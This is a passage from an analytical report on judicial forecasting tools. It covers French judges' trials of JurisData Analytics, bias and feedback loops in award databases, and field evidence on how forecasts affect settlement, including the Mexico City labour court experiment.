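This can happen even if neither tool has made a mistake. Suppose that ten past claimants resembled the warehouse supervisor. Four lost and received nothing, and the others received €8,000, €10,000, €12,000, €14,000, €16,000 and €20,000. One tool includes the losers and reports a median of €9,000. Another counts only successful claims and reports €13,000. The supervisor's lawyer would treat an offer of €10,000 very differently depending on which figure they saw. Tools can also cover different years or courts, or combine sums that another tool reports separately.

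A comparison of this kind shows how much the choice of tool matters, but not which tool is best, because two products could agree closely and both be wrong. The awards also date from 2012 to 2016, when judges had much more freedom over the amount. An ordinance of September 2017 later introduced a statutory scale for unfair dismissal awards, known as the Macron scale.

Hyde and colleagues conclude that a careful lawyer should, in theory, check several tools against one another, but that subscribing to all of them would be too expensive for many firms.

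### Family judges try JurisData Analytics

The same project included a trial with the family judges of a large French city, run by Christian Licoppe, the sociologist who had studied the 2017 trial. The judges had access to JurisData Analytics for three months from the beginning of 2021, later extended by two, and promised to use it as much as they could. Licoppe interviewed them and observed their work.

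The trial concerned the "prestation compensatoire", a sum that one spouse pays the other to make up for the difference in living conditions that a divorce creates. The law lists what the judge must consider, including the length of the marriage and the spouses' health, careers, assets and pensions, but it does not say how much weight to give each factor. One judge described multiplying an annual amount by half the number of years the couple had lived together, and admitted having no particular reason for choosing half. The judge also said that a file might get €28,000 on a Monday and €15,000 on a Tuesday.

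These judges seemed to have more to gain from a tool than the employment judges with their spreadsheet. Formulas for the payment existed, but the judges used them loosely. The judge who made the remark about Mondays and Tuesdays complained that none of them calculated the pension rights a wife had lost by working part-time, which this judge considered most important.

Hyde and colleagues are inconsistent about how many judges took part. They mention interviews with five and a trial with six, while their description of who did what adds up to seven:

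- two did not use the tool at all, for lack of time;
- one used it three or four times before a connection problem interrupted the work;
- one asked a student intern to explore two difficult cases with it;
- one had only six files with a claim for the payment, and in three of those the spouses already agreed;
- two used it for about ten cases.

Ten cases is a small number, since one judge estimated that about ten files a month involved this payment. Even the most frequent users probably consulted the tool for no more than a third of the claims they handled.

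The main reason was lack of time, as each family judge had to produce 80 to 100 decisions a month, compared with 30 or 40 for colleagues in the civil chamber. One judge who never used the tool said she could not spare more than ten minutes on a case. Another estimated that checking whether a past decision really matched took at least half an hour, because the summary gave the spouses' incomes and other facts but not which of these had influenced the decision. On ordinary files the judges already had a figure in mind from experience, and one said the machine was not needed for simple cases.

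Judges elsewhere have shown similarly little enthusiasm for software. Licoppe and Dumoulin cite Angèle Christin's fieldwork in American criminal courts, where judges did not always use the recidivism scores available to them, or did not use them when making the decision itself. In both settings, the presence of a tool in a court does not mean that judges use it.

### The cases that needed help most

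The family judges thought JurisData Analytics would be most useful in unusual cases, particularly those involving great wealth, where their sense of ordinary household budgets no longer helped. But these cases also had the fewest precedents. The database held about 10,000 decisions, and after a judge had entered the spouses' incomes, the number of children and the length of the marriage, adding another criterion left too few decisions to be useful. One judge also complained that the most recent decisions seemed to date from about 2016.

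In one file a wife asked for €4.5 million. The judge was afraid of making a serious mistake and searched for comparable cases. She found some very large sums, but none in similar circumstances. The spouses then reached an agreement, so the judge never had to choose a figure.

Another case shows how hard it can be to describe a file to the software. The husband had earned about €3,000 a month for years, but shortly before the judgment he lost his job and began receiving €1,675 in unemployment benefit. The judge did not know which income to enter. The sensible course was to search with both and weigh the two results, but this doubled the work and still relied on the judge's own view of how soon the husband would find another job.

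Sometimes even a good match was no use, because a judge may not award more than the claimant asks for. One judge said that if she found similar cases with awards of €150,000 or €200,000, but the wife's lawyer had asked for only €50,000, she would have to award €50,000.

### Did the judges change their figures?

Hyde and colleagues report no case in which a judge chose a figure and then abandoned it after seeing the tool's results. Judges usually used the tool to confirm their decisions. One judge always reached a decision before checking it with the tool, which she did three times. The results supported her twice, and once she found nothing comparable.

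In one child maintenance case, a very well-paid father was paying about €3,300 a month for an 11-year-old girl, which the judge already thought absurd. She searched for similar cases and found none. The highest payment she found was €1,500, for a child with costly hobbies, whereas this girl had no special expenses. She said the search had guided her and strengthened her view, and she cut the payment substantially.

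Another judge was deciding a case in which the husband had a rare and lucrative profession and the wife had stayed at home. She found several similar decisions, but her colleagues' awards were far from the figure she had in mind. She read their reasons and briefly wondered whether she was being too strict, but kept her own figure. She explained that the facts were much the same but she interpreted them differently. She did not think that a wife who had chosen to stay at home and had lived comfortably had sacrificed much.

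Both judges ended up more or less where they had started, though they treated the results in opposite ways. The first took the results as support even though she had found no true match, since the father's income was far above those in the other decisions. The second had found good matches but set them aside. Judges who can decide which past cases count as similar can easily find support for a view they already hold, and a tool that leaves this choice to the user may do little to correct a judge whose decisions differ from those of other judges.

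But all this comes from the judges' own accounts, and judges have good reason to play down a program's influence, because under French law they are supposed to decide each case themselves. People are also poor at noticing what has swayed them. If a judge vaguely intends to award "around €20,000", sees an average of €26,000 and settles on €23,000, she may sincerely remember the search as having confirmed her own figure.

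Two of the judges worried about being influenced in this way. One hoped to keep her free will but added that "one is influenced, necessarily". The judge in the maintenance case said that when she was short of time, she was tempted to look first at what others had awarded instead of working through the documents. She told herself this was a trap, but looked anyway. Her remark suggests that the influence may be strongest in the busiest courts, which also have the most reason to buy software.

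### The injured mechanic

In an earlier trial of JurisData Analytics, judges in a civil chamber used it for personal injury claims. One judge had a case brought by a man hurt in a street fight. The man was working as a cable fitter but said that he was a mechanic and would take over his father's garage. He claimed €25,000 for the harm to his career, with very little evidence. The judge was unsure whether to reject this part of the claim or award a small sum.

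The software worked well here. The database followed the Dintilhac list of heads of damage, so the French judge could go straight to harm to a career, narrow the search and find five or six similar decisions. In the closest one, the court of appeal of Fort-de-France, in Martinique, had awarded only €400 or €500 to a victim whose evidence was also thin. The judge followed the same reasoning and awarded €2,000.

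He insisted that he had taken the reasoning from that decision and not the amount, and that he would have reasoned the same way on his own. That may be true, but he had been hesitating between awarding nothing and awarding something, and he chose to award something after reading the decision. Of all the cases in these trials, the tool most plausibly affected the outcome in this one. The effect came from one well-argued precedent, which an ordinary search engine could also have found, though more slowly.

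Hyde and colleagues use the contrast between the two trials to suggest that a tool's influence depends on the type of dispute. In personal injury, standard categories and ranges make it easier to find close matches, so a judge may start treating them almost as binding precedents. In divorce, more depends on the judge's view of how the couple lived, so the judge is freer to disagree with the tool. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence comes mainly from one mechanic's case and one couple's divorce. The judges also differed, and one with strong views might have ignored the Fort-de-France case too.

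They also suggest that such tools could make decisions more uniform. None of the three trials could test this, because the judges worked on different files.

### What a controlled experiment would need

Neither Licoppe and Dumoulin nor Hyde and colleagues describe a comparison group of judges who decided the same files without the software. With such a group, researchers could have measured how much the software influenced the judges, who could only guess at its effect themselves.

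In the basic design, every judge receives the same file, and some, chosen at random, also see an estimate from the tool. The researchers then compare the two groups' average award, the spread of their awards and the time they took. A smaller spread among the judges who saw the estimate would mean that it had made their awards more consistent.

The researchers would measure anchoring, or how strongly a figure pulls judges towards it, by showing different estimates to different groups. Suppose one group sees an estimate of €9,000 for the injured cyclist's suffering and another sees €19,000. If they award €12,500 and €15,500 on average, the €10,000 difference in the estimates has produced a €3,000 difference in the awards, so the pull is 30%. At 0% the judges would be ignoring the tool, and at 100% they would be passing on its whole error to the victim.

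The experiment would need far more judges than the French trials had. If awards on this file had a standard deviation of €5,000, the researchers would need about 100 judges in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of €2,000. They would need fewer if each judge decided several files. With six judges and one file, they could easily miss even a large effect.

Greater agreement among judges would not prove that they were deciding better, since they might all be moving towards a wrong figure. A good experiment would therefore include some faulty estimates, such as the apparent misprint in the Mornet guideline's disability table. If most judges corrected the misprint in a colleague's table but accepted it from a computer, a court would want to know that before installing the software.

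An experiment with invented files would leave out the pressure of a real caseload, which the family judges thought mattered a great deal. To find out whether real judgments improve, researchers would have to introduce the tool in some chambers before others and compare them on measures such as reversals on appeal and how fully the judges answered the parties' arguments. The French trials recorded neither. The number of appeals alone would be a poor measure, because a losing party might decide not to appeal if they expected the court of appeal to look at the same figure.

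## Equal treatment, disagreement between judges and bias in past awards

Supporters of forecasts for judges have one especially strong argument, which is that two people with the same injury should not receive different sums just because different judges heard their cases. It has four premises:

1. Courts should treat like cases alike.
2. Judges who receive the same file often reach very different results.
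3. If they all saw the same forecast, their results would be closer together.
4. The gain in equality would be worth more than any loss of accuracy or of attention to the individual.

The French trials could not test this argument because the judges worked on different cases. Economists came closer to testing it by giving many people the same child support cases and letting half of those people consult a table of suggested amounts.

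### One file, many judges

*La barémisation de la justice* (Bourreau-Dubois, Deffains and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 300 first-year trainee judges. Each trainee set a monthly payment in the same 48 simplified cases, which produced about 14,400 decisions. The cases combined two family sizes, three pairs of parental incomes, two visiting arrangements and four pairs of proposals from the parents. Half of the trainees could use the indicative table that French judges have had since 2010.

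The trainees had identical files, so the disagreement must have come from them. Those with the table disagreed less on average, but the spread fell in only three-quarters of the cases and rose in the other twelve. The researchers' summary does not give the size of the differences in euros, so it is better evidence that people disagree about the same file than that they disagree widely.

Bourreau-Dubois explained the twelve exceptions in the Mission de recherche Droit et Justice's conference proceedings, *Barémisation de la justice* (2022). The spread in awards tended to rise when the father earned €1,900 a month, the mother earned €1,000, and she asked for only €150. The table suggested €192 for one child, but a judge may not award more than the parent requests. Some trainees with the table apparently stopped at €150 while others went higher. Trainees without the table had no such reason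 to exceed €150.

Experienced judges would probably make this mistake less often, as the researchers acknowledge. A forecast that exceeds the claim could still cause the same conflict, and judges might resolve it differently.

Evidence from real courts is also mixed. Bourreau-Dubois and colleagues compared four sets of about 2,000 rulings each, from before and after the table appeared. Payments seemed to become more consistent when the parents' proposals were far apart or the mother earned more, but less consistent when the father offered nothing or earned more. In a survey of 161 family judges, nine in ten had used the table in the previous year, so judges were not simply ignoring it, although those who liked it may have been more willing to answer.

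A forecast might influence judges more or less than a printed table does. Judges would also need to see the same forecast, since those who used tools that gave different forecasts could end up disagreeing more.

### Sentencing guidelines and similar-case systems

American courts adopted guidelines earlier, first for child support and then for criminal sentences. Researchers disagree about their effects. Bourreau-Dubois and colleagues cite several studies in which criminal sentences varied more after courts adopted guidelines. Myriam Doriat-Duban, an economist on the same team, told the Mission de recherche Droit et Justice conference that differences between judges had narrowed but remained fairly large.

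Doriat-Duban also described studies in which white women received lighter sentences than white men, who received lighter sentences than Black men. These influences seem to have become stronger when binding guidelines became advisory. Forecasts are also advisory, so judges may follow them in some cases and depart from them in others because of the same influences the forecasts were supposed to remove.

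Courts in China and Taiwan have introduced systems that show judges similar cases or past sentences. To test whether such a system makes sentencing more consistent, researchers could compare judges who receive cases at random, in courts with and without the system, before and after its introduction. If the system works, the judges' average sentences should move closer together in the courts that have it. A narrower overall range of sentences would not be enough to show this, because the mix of offences may have changed.

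South Korea's Supreme Court plans to use AI to improve its sentencing system. Choi and Oh (2026) reviewed Korean research on predicting judgments and found no legal study that had evaluated a Korean model and no study written jointly by an engineer and a lawyer. Korean researchers therefore have little basis so far for saying whether such a tool would reduce disparities.

### Who decides which cases are alike

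Comparing awards in real cases always requires deciding which victims are comparable, a step that identical files make unnecessary. French law sets no criteria for valuing many non-financial losses, so courts can reasonably disagree about what makes two victims similar. Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier give the example of a child whose parent has died. One court may put most weight on whether the child lived with the parent, and another on the child's age.

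In a hypothetical example, three people have each lost their father: a ten-year-old who lived with him, a ten-year-old who did not, and a thirty-year-old who did. A court that goes by age would treat the two ten-year-olds alike, while a court that goes by living arrangements would group the first child with the thirty-year-old. A model fitted to both courts' awards gives some weight to each factor, so its forecast is a compromise that neither court applies. Judges who followed the model would agree more, but only because its developer had combined two different views of which claimants are alike.

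Doriat-Duban prefers a deliberately constructed guideline for this reason. A legislature can choose the criteria openly, and voters can object to them. Software that works from past decisions may reproduce the judges' subjective preferences. This is a good argument for making somebody publicly responsible for the criteria, although a legislature can also choose bad ones.

### Agreement on the wrong figure

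A shared forecast can be wrong and still make awards more accurate. Take the injured cyclist's suffering, and assume for the sake of argument that the right sum is €14,000. Judges get it right on average, but their figures have a standard deviation of €3,000. Each judge then awards the midpoint between a personal figure and the forecast. If the forecast is wrong by b, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is

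√((3,000/2)² + (b/2)²).

With a forecast of €16,000, the forecast's error b is €2,000, and the judges' typical error falls from €3,000 to about €1,800. With a forecast of €20,000, their typical error rises to about €3,350. The judges would do better without the forecast only if it were wrong by more than about €5,200. Critics who say that agreement on a wrong figure is worthless therefore overstate their case.

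When judges share an error, it doesn't average out across cases. Without a forecast, some victims get too much and others too little, so an insurer that pays 1,000 similar claims pays about the right total. If every judge sees a forecast of €8,000, the average award falls from €14,000 to €11,000, and the insurer saves €3 million at the victims' expense. The error is also harder to notice, because judges who agree with one another appear to be right. An appeal may not correct it if the appeal judges see the same forecast.

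Making awards more uniform can also change their level. Bourreau-Dubois and colleagues applied the 2017 scale for unfair dismissal to about 400 earlier awards from the Paris labour court. Roughly 10% were below the scale's minimum, just over 30% were within its limits and 60% were above its maximum, so the scale would have made the awards more uniform mainly by reducing them. Most of the workers whose awards exceeded the maximum had very short service.

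The government made that choice openly, whereas a forecast distorted by bad data could cut awards without anyone having decided to. Bourreau-Dubois and colleagues also warn that limits on one kind of award may lead workers to claim more under other headings, such as notice pay, so some of the disparity could shift to those headings.

### Individual assessment

Many French lawyers object that a standard figure neglects the individual victim's loss, as they did with DataJust. Economists make a related distinction between horizontal equity, which means treating similar people alike, and vertical equity, which means treating different people differently. Doriat-Duban warns that a guideline may reduce justified differences between awards along with unjustified ones.

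For example, two victims might both have their suffering rated 4 out of 7, although one had a single operation and the other had five. If the database does not record operations, a tool will give both the same forecast. A judge who moves both awards halfway towards that forecast will halve the difference between them.

The child support experiment only partly supports this worry. With the table, trainees gave more weight to the parents' incomes and the time the child spent with the father, which the table includes, and less to a father's failure to offer anything, which it leaves out. This was probably an improvement, because a father's refusal to pay is a poor measure of what a child needs. But in an injury case, a table may leave out the detail that matters most.

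Supporters of the tools can reply that French courts already standardise awards without much scrutiny. The École nationale de la magistrature describes its guideline as an aid to harmonisation that is not meant to impose uniformity. But in a study of 307 first-instance rulings from 2019 to early 2021, Quézel-Ambrunaz found that many judges awarded exactly the sum it suggests for lasting disability. The earlier study of appeal rulings had found no clear match with the guideline for that head of damage.

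Lawyers are partly responsible. In Lyon and Bordeaux they generally claimed the guideline amount for lasting disability, so judges could not award more. In Caen and Toulon they asked for more, and judges sometimes agreed. Asking for more carried little risk, because judges very rarely responded by going below the guideline. An injured person in Lyon may miss out on individual assessment because their lawyer claimed only the guideline amount.

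In criminal courts too, researchers who spoke at the Mission de recherche Droit et Justice conference found regular patterns in the sentences of judges who said they used no scale. Rejecting an official tool will not stop judges from relying on habits and unofficial tables.

This reply weakens the objection, but another standard figure could still do harm. A better tool would help lawyers and judges recognise when a case is unusual. Quézel-Ambrunaz (2021), in *Présentation étude Demandes, Offres, Décisions en matière de dommage corporel*, advises the makers of guidelines to publish their methods, make the underlying decisions accessible, correct biases, show extreme awards, and say whether a figure is a minimum, a median or something else. A lawyer who could read the decisions behind the highest awards would have a much better basis for asking for more.

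### Lower awards for women

Greater consistency is less attractive if past awards were unfair to some people. Belz, Charpentier and Geoffard (2021), in *Accidents de la circulation*, analysed 258,095 non-fatal French road injuries from 1997 to 2014. Men received more than women, both in settlements and in court, after the researchers allowed for age, injury severity, degree of suffering and extent of permanent disability.

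Their list of controls does not include the victim's income, however, and total compensation includes lost earnings. Since men earn more on average, some of the gap may reflect differences in pay. That would not make this part of the gap fair, but its cause would be different from judges valuing women's pain less.

Quézel-Ambrunaz's findings on lasting disability avoid this problem, because that head of damage does not compensate for lost pay. Quézel-Ambrunaz compared each award with the guideline amount for someone of the same age and disability rate, and found that men obtained awards above it more easily than women did. The sample was small and came partly from lawyers who chose to send in decisions, so it may not be typical. Neither this article nor the presentation by Belz and colleagues gives a percentage for the gap.

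Even identical sums might not be equal treatment. The Mornet table does not vary by sex, but women live longer on average, so a woman who receives the same lump sum as a man for a permanent disability typically gets less for each year she lives with it. A developer who wants to remove bias has to decide whether equality means the same total or the same amount per year.

Bias can also arise before anyone calculates an award. Serre (2024) cites a 2007 survey in which women were less likely than men to have work-related harm officially recognised. A database of awards excludes women whose claims failed at that stage, so a model could value men's and women's successful claims equally and still miss most of the inequality.

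### Differences between courts

Belz and colleagues also found differences between the districts of France's courts of appeal. In their charts, these range from roughly 20% below to 20% above for settlements, and from about 5% below to 10% above for court awards. Victims in the Aix-en-Provence district were more likely to sue and received less both in settlements and in court. Those in the Rennes district were less likely to sue and received larger settlements.

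Carnis, Vaillant and Dervaux found less variation in *Is injury compensation inequitable?*, a study of road victims from 2002 to 2008. They described inequalities across the country as strikingly low, although the victim's age and sex played a major part. The two studies covered different years and may have used different standards for what counts as a large difference. A gap of 5% can be statistically significant in a sample of a quarter of a million people without being large.

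A low average award is also weak evidence that a court is ungenerous, because local lawyers may be asking for less, as the contrast between Lyon and Caen shows. A tool that displays average awards by court without the amounts claimed could lead lawyers in Lyon to keep their claims low, which would keep the average low too.

Victims may also receive different amounts depending on whether they sue in a civil or an administrative court. A patient injured in a public hospital normally sues in an administrative court, and one injured in a private clinic sues in a civil court. *Synthèse Etude comparative des indemnisations des dommages corporels* describes a database of 1,140 appeal rulings from 2011 to 2013, split almost equally between the two types of court. According to Quézel-Ambrunaz and Rivollier, the study found that administrative courts awarded less.

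Local guidelines can make each court more consistent while preserving regional differences. The Mission de recherche Droit et Justice proceedings compare how prosecutors' offices handled first-time drink-drivers with between 1.00 and 1.20 milligrams of alcohol per litre of breath. One office offered a penalty agreed out of court. Four used a simplified written procedure that could not lead to prison. Three used procedures that could lead to up to one or two years in prison, depending on which one the prosecutor chose. Drivers within a district might all be treated the same way, while a driver a few kilometres away could face much harsher treatment.

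Forecasting tools also raise this issue, because the most accurate forecast for a litigant may be worse for equal treatment. A tool that uses only local rulings will describe the local court accurately, but it will also help to keep that court's habits in place. Using national rulings may make courts' decisions more alike but give a lawyer a less accurate idea of what the local judge will do.

### Why removing sex from the data may not help

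Deleting the victim's sex from the data may not prevent a model from repeating a gap between men and women, because other facts can act as proxies, meaning that they carry some of the same information.

Suppose that men with a certain injury received €14,000 for suffering and women €12,000. Half of the victims are women, and 80% of the women but only 20% of the men work part-time. Working hours did not influence the judges. With sex deleted from the data, the model forecasts the average award for each working-hours group, which is €12,400 for part-time workers and €13,600 for full-time workers.

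The average forecast is then €12,640 for women and €13,360 for men, which reduces the gap from €2,000 to €720. The model also gives a man who works part-time a lower forecast for no good reason. Further proxies, such as occupation, could restore more of the original gap.

Including sex when fitting the model and then neutralising it when making the forecast can be better. In this example, the model would correctly attribute the difference to sex and give working hours no weight. The developer could then calculate each victim's forecast once as a man and once as a woman and use the average, which is €13,000 for every victim. This only works if the data include the victim's sex, which anonymised judgments sometimes do not reveal. Without that information, outsiders also find it much harder to check whether the gap exists.

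### The claims that never reach a judge

Judgments are also an unrepresentative sample of injuries. In the road accident data, 94% of claims settled. The average payment was €20,448 in a settlement, €72,022 in a first-instance judgment and €233,688 on appeal. Payments averaged about €90,000 for claims that went to court, compared with about €24,400 for all claims. DataJust relied only on appeal rulings, but just 1% of road injury claims reached that stage.

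A model can adjust for the greater severity of injuries that go to court if the data include severity, but it cannot easily adjust for unrecorded reasons why one victim sued and another with the same injury did not.

Belz and colleagues describe the choice with a formula. A victim goes to court if

D × (E − (ρ/2) × V) > offer,

where E is the expected award, V is its variance, ρ measures how much the victim dislikes risk, and D is a discount for having to wait. Imagine two victims with the same injury and an offer of €14,000. Both expect a court to award €18,000, with a standard deviation of €5,000, and both take off 10% for the delay. The first is fairly relaxed about risk (ρ = 0.0001), so going to court is worth about €15,100 and that victim sues. The second dislikes risk more (ρ = 0.0004), so court is worth only €11,700 and that victim accepts the offer. The judgments will include the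 first victim but not the second.

People who sue may have larger losses than their files suggest. Solignac, in a Sciences Po working paper on French road accidents, models an insurer that must make an offer without knowing the victim's full loss. A victim whose pain is worse than the medical rating indicates has more reason to refuse the offer. A model fitted to judgments would then overestimate the value of the same recorded injury for victims who settle. Fitting a model to judgments would do little harm if people who sue differed from those who settle only in their attitude to risk.

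Selection can also create a misleading difference between men and women, or hide a real one. According to *Gender Differences in Legal Disputes*, women who sued their employers in French labour courts were less likely than men to settle before trial, except in dismissal cases. They were also more likely to win at trial, other things being equal. The study suggests that this was because women brought stronger cases, although judges may instead have favoured them. If women's cases were stronger, equal success rates would have been a sign of bias against them.

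Selection is a less likely explanation for the gap in road injury payments. Belz and colleagues found that a victim's sex had no effect on the decision to sue, and their statistical method corrects for each victim receiving either a settlement or a judgment. Older victims, however, were less likely to go to court, so judgments alone would under-represent them.

### When forecasts become part of the data

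An invented example shows how a tool could make judges more consistent without making them fairer. Five judges value a man's suffering at €10,000, €12,000, €14,000, €16,000 and €18,000. For a woman with the same injury, each judge's figure is €2,000 lower. Each judge then sees a forecast and awards the midpoint between it and their own figure.

| Forecast shown to the judges | Awards to the man | Awards to the woman | Average gap |
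|---|---|---|---|
| None | €10,000 to €18,000 | €8,000 to €16,000 | €2,000 |
| Past average for each sex (€14,000 and €12,000) | €12,000 to €16,000 | €10,000 to €14,000 | €2,000 |
| Pooled average (€13,000 for both) | €11,500 to €15,500 | €10,500 to €14,500 | €1,000 |

Both forecasts halve the spread between judges, from €8,000 to €4,000. The forecast that reproduces past averages still gives the woman €2,000 less than the man. The pooled average halves that gap to €1,000 by raising her awards and lowering his. A court that measured only the spread between judges would think the two tools equally good.

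The new awards then enter the database, and the company refits its model. With separate averages for men and women, the forecasts are still €14,000 and €12,000, but their average error has fallen from €2,400 to €1,200 because the judges' awards have moved closer to them. The company could truthfully advertise a large improvement in accuracy even though its forecasts had not changed.

Over time, the judges may come to see their recent awards as their own view of what the injury is worth. The spread between their awards would then halve again with each round, to €2,000 and then €1,000. Eventually they would agree almost perfectly, but they would still award the woman €2,000 less than the man. With the pooled forecast, that gap would also keep halving.

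Forecasts can also slow justified changes. Suppose all the judges conclude that awards should rise by 10%, which would take the pooled average from €13,000 to €14,300. Because they still go halfway towards the old forecast, the average rises only to €13,650 in the first round. If the company refits the model on those awards alone, the next average is €13,975. The average would rise more slowly if the model were also fitted to many older awards. If every judge awarded the forecast, the average would never rise.

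Quézel-Ambrunaz identifies this circularity in the existing guideline. Its values for lasting disability rose by 10% in autumn 2020, and the stated reason was a change in what appeal courts were awarding. But since judges largely follow the guideline, their awards can justify a change only if some of them first depart from it.

Developers could reduce the problem by fitting later models only to the awards of judges who had not seen a forecast. Courts would have to record which judges had seen one and leave some judges without the tool. Even then, those judges might be following the Mornet guideline.

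## Whether forecasts help parties to settle, and who gains

Most disputes end without a judgment, so forecasts may matter more in negotiations than in court. Supporters of predictive justice expect forecasts to lead to more settlements, which would mean fewer trials and cheaper justice. They assume that people go to trial mainly because they disagree about who will win.

### How a shared forecast makes room for a deal

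George Priest and Benjamin Klein published the standard model of settlement in 1984. As Lera and colleagues summarise it, a dispute goes to trial when the two sides' estimates of the claimant's chances differ by more than the savings from settling.

Suppose a claimant sues for €100,000 and each side would spend €10,000 on a trial, whoever wins. The claimant estimates a 70% chance of winning, so she expects a trial to bring her €70,000 minus €10,000, or €60,000. The defendant puts the claimant's chance at 40%, so he expects a trial to cost him €40,000 plus €10,000, or €50,000. The claimant needs at least €60,000 to settle and the defendant will pay at most €50,000, so they go to court.

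If both sides accept a forecast of 55%, the claimant needs only €45,000 and the defendant will pay up to €65,000. Any sum in between leaves both better off than a trial. In general, no deal is possible if

(p₁ − p₂) × J > C₁ + C₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the claimant's and the defendant's estimates of the claimant's chance, J is the sum at stake, and C₁ and C₂ are their costs. In the example, a gap of up to 20 percentage points would still have allowed a deal. With the same costs and €1 million at stake, the two estimates would have to be within two points of each other.

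An inaccurate forecast can still produce a settlement, so more settlements do not prove that a tool works well. If both sides believed a forecast that the claimant had a 30% chance of winning, they would settle for between €20,000 and €40,000. A claimant whose real chance was 55% would then get less than a trial was worth.

A forecast can prevent a settlement if only one side sees it. Suppose a claim is worth €100,000 and a trial would cost each side €10,000. If the claimant expects a 50% chance of winning and the defendant puts the claimant's chance at 40%, they could settle for between €40,000 and €50,000. If the claimant alone then buys a tool that forecasts a 65% chance, the claimant's minimum rises to €55,000, which is more than the defendant would pay. Private tools that return different figures could therefore cause trials as well as prevent them.

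### When uncertainty helps

This calculation assumes that both sides care only about the average result. Many people would accept less to avoid the risk of getting nothing. If the claimant in the first example would give up €12,000 for certainty, the claimant's minimum falls from €60,000 to €48,000. The defendant will pay €50,000, so the two sides can settle even though they still disagree about the odds.

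In *Incentives to cooperate and the discretionary power of courts in divorce law*, Deffains and Langlais (2006) model divorcing parents who either agree on maintenance or leave it to a judge. The judge either follows a strict scale or uses discretion. In their model, more uncertainty about the judge's decision gives risk-averse parents a stronger reason to agree. A binding scale could therefore reduce settlements, so a government that wants more of them would do better with an advisory scale.

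The objection is stronger against binding scales, which make the court's decision itself more certain, than against forecasts, which only help the two sides agree on the odds. A claimant with a forecast of 55% still has a 45% chance of losing, and has as much reason as before to fear a trial. The objection would be stronger if judges began to follow the forecasts, or if better tools could often replace a forecast of 55% with a reliable one of 95%. In Lera and colleagues' American data, cases of intermediate predictability settled most often, which suggests that neither certainty nor uncertainty always encourages settlement.

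### What guidelines did to settlement

Economists have studied guidelines for longer than they have studied forecasts, and *Les barèmes, outils d'aide à la décision* (Bourreau-Dubois, Deffains and colleagues, 2021) reviews the results. Much of the research it cites concerns guilty pleas in the United States, where a defendant who pleads guilty is in effect settling with the prosecutor. If fear of an unpredictable sentence leads people to plead guilty, sentencing guidelines should have made pleas rarer.

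In a theoretical model from 2000, Reinganum concluded that sentencing guidelines should make no difference to the rate of guilty pleas. In a 2001 study of federal court records, Taha found that pleas became more common after the guidelines came in. Predictability explained only part of the increase. Prosecutors had also started to reduce the charges before bringing the case to the judge, so that defendants who pleaded guilty fell under a more lenient part of the guidelines.

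A guideline can even lead to a dispute. Allen and Brinig argued in 2012 that child support scales may encourage the parent who keeps the children to file for divorce if the payments are too generous.

French researchers have become more cautious about whether guidelines help parties settle. In *Que peut-on attendre d'un barème de pension alimentaire pour enfant*, Bourreau-Dubois and Jeandidier (2012) thought the French child support table was likely to encourage settlement in certain circumstances. By 2019, Bourreau-Dubois and colleagues had concluded from the research that guidelines do not reliably increase settlement. Their experiment with trainee judges measured disagreement between judges, so it could not show whether guidelines affect settlement. Prison sentences are also a poor guide to how people bargain over money.

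### Forecasts in Mexico City's labour court

Much better evidence comes from a field experiment with real disputes, which Sadka, Seira and Woodruff ran with Mexico City's labour court and reported in *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (2018). The court receives more than 35,000 cases a year and concludes fewer than 30,000. Most claimants are dismissed workers who say their employer has not paid the severance they are owed, which is at least 90 days' wages.

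The researchers fitted models to finished cases, using facts from the initial claim such as wages, hours and length of service. They then gave the parties in randomly chosen cases a one-page forecast for their dispute, and an assistant explained it in about five minutes. The first phase covered cases at any stage, and the second covered first hearings.

| Cases | Settled that day without a forecast | Settled that day with a forecast |
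|---|---|---|
| Any stage, all cases | 6% | about 11% |
| Any stage, worker present | 19% | about 35% |
| First hearing, all cases | 16% | about 20% |
| First hearing, worker present | 27% | about 41% |

The results for first hearings narrowly missed statistical significance on their own, but the two phases produced closely similar results, and the effect for workers who were present is significant when the researchers combine the phases. A leaflet that advertised the court's conciliators without giving a forecast had no effect.

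Workers attended only 18% of hearings. When they were absent and their lawyers received the forecast, it had almost no effect on whether cases settled, either that day or over the next three and a half years. Sadka and colleagues infer that lawyers did not pass the information on. Private lawyers typically charged about $100 to file a claim and took 30% of any money the worker recovered. A worker with a single case and no wages often can't risk waiting years for a judgment the way a lawyer with thirty other cases can.

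Persuasion may explain some of the effect. In the second phase, each side's sheet gave the likely settlement and a reason to fear a trial. Workers saw how often people like them had collected nothing, while employers saw how much successful workers had collected. But the effect was about as large in the first phase, when both sides received the same sheet.

#### Overconfident workers and lawyers

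Lera and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which litigants and lawyers were overconfident about their cases. In the Mexican surveys, workers in the first phase put their chance of winning at 79% on average, while employers' lawyers put their side's chance at 68%. These figures add up to 147%, so they cannot both be right. The model estimated the workers' chance at 41%. The workers' lawyers were as overconfident as their clients.

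In the second phase, the overconfidence was mainly on the workers' side. The workers expected an 80% chance of winning, while the model estimated 33%. The employers' lawyers expected only a 40% chance of winning, which was too pessimistic if the model was right.

In a third phase, Sadka and colleagues gave forecasts to dismissed workers who had not yet sued. The workers had put their chances of winning at 89%, and the forecast lowered this by only six percentage points. Yet the share who settled within two months rose from 39% to about 45%, so correcting overconfidence seems to explain only part of the increase. In the earlier phases, the parties did not simply adopt the predicted sum. Only 29% of settlements were within a quarter of it when the parties had received a forecast, compared with 24% when they had not.

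#### Whether the workers were better off

By 2020, cases with a forecast were about seven percentage points more likely to have settled than cases without one, and about seven points less likely to have ended with a court ruling and nothing for the worker. Many of the extra settlements probably went to workers who would otherwise have lost. In the third phase, workers who received a forecast were also less likely to report trouble paying for food or basic services two months later.

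The average sum workers received, after legal fees and an allowance for delay, did not clearly rise. An improvement appears only in an analysis that gives more weight to small payments. When workers were present to see the forecast, fewer ended up with very little, but fewer also received very large awards. The typical worker probably gained, while a few may have given up a large sum.

The forecasts also reproduced an injustice. More than half of the workers who had won past judgments collected nothing, often because the employer had hidden its assets or gone bankrupt. A worker who accepts a low offer for this reason is sensible, but the employer benefits from other employers' refusal to pay. Sadka and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that workers need to know how the court really works.

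The Mexican results may not carry over to French injury claims. Only about 55% of cases in the Mexican court settled, compared with 94% of claims in the French road accident data, so a forecast could hardly raise the French settlement rate. The amount the insurer pays matters more to the injured cyclist than whether the claim settles.

### Who keeps the savings

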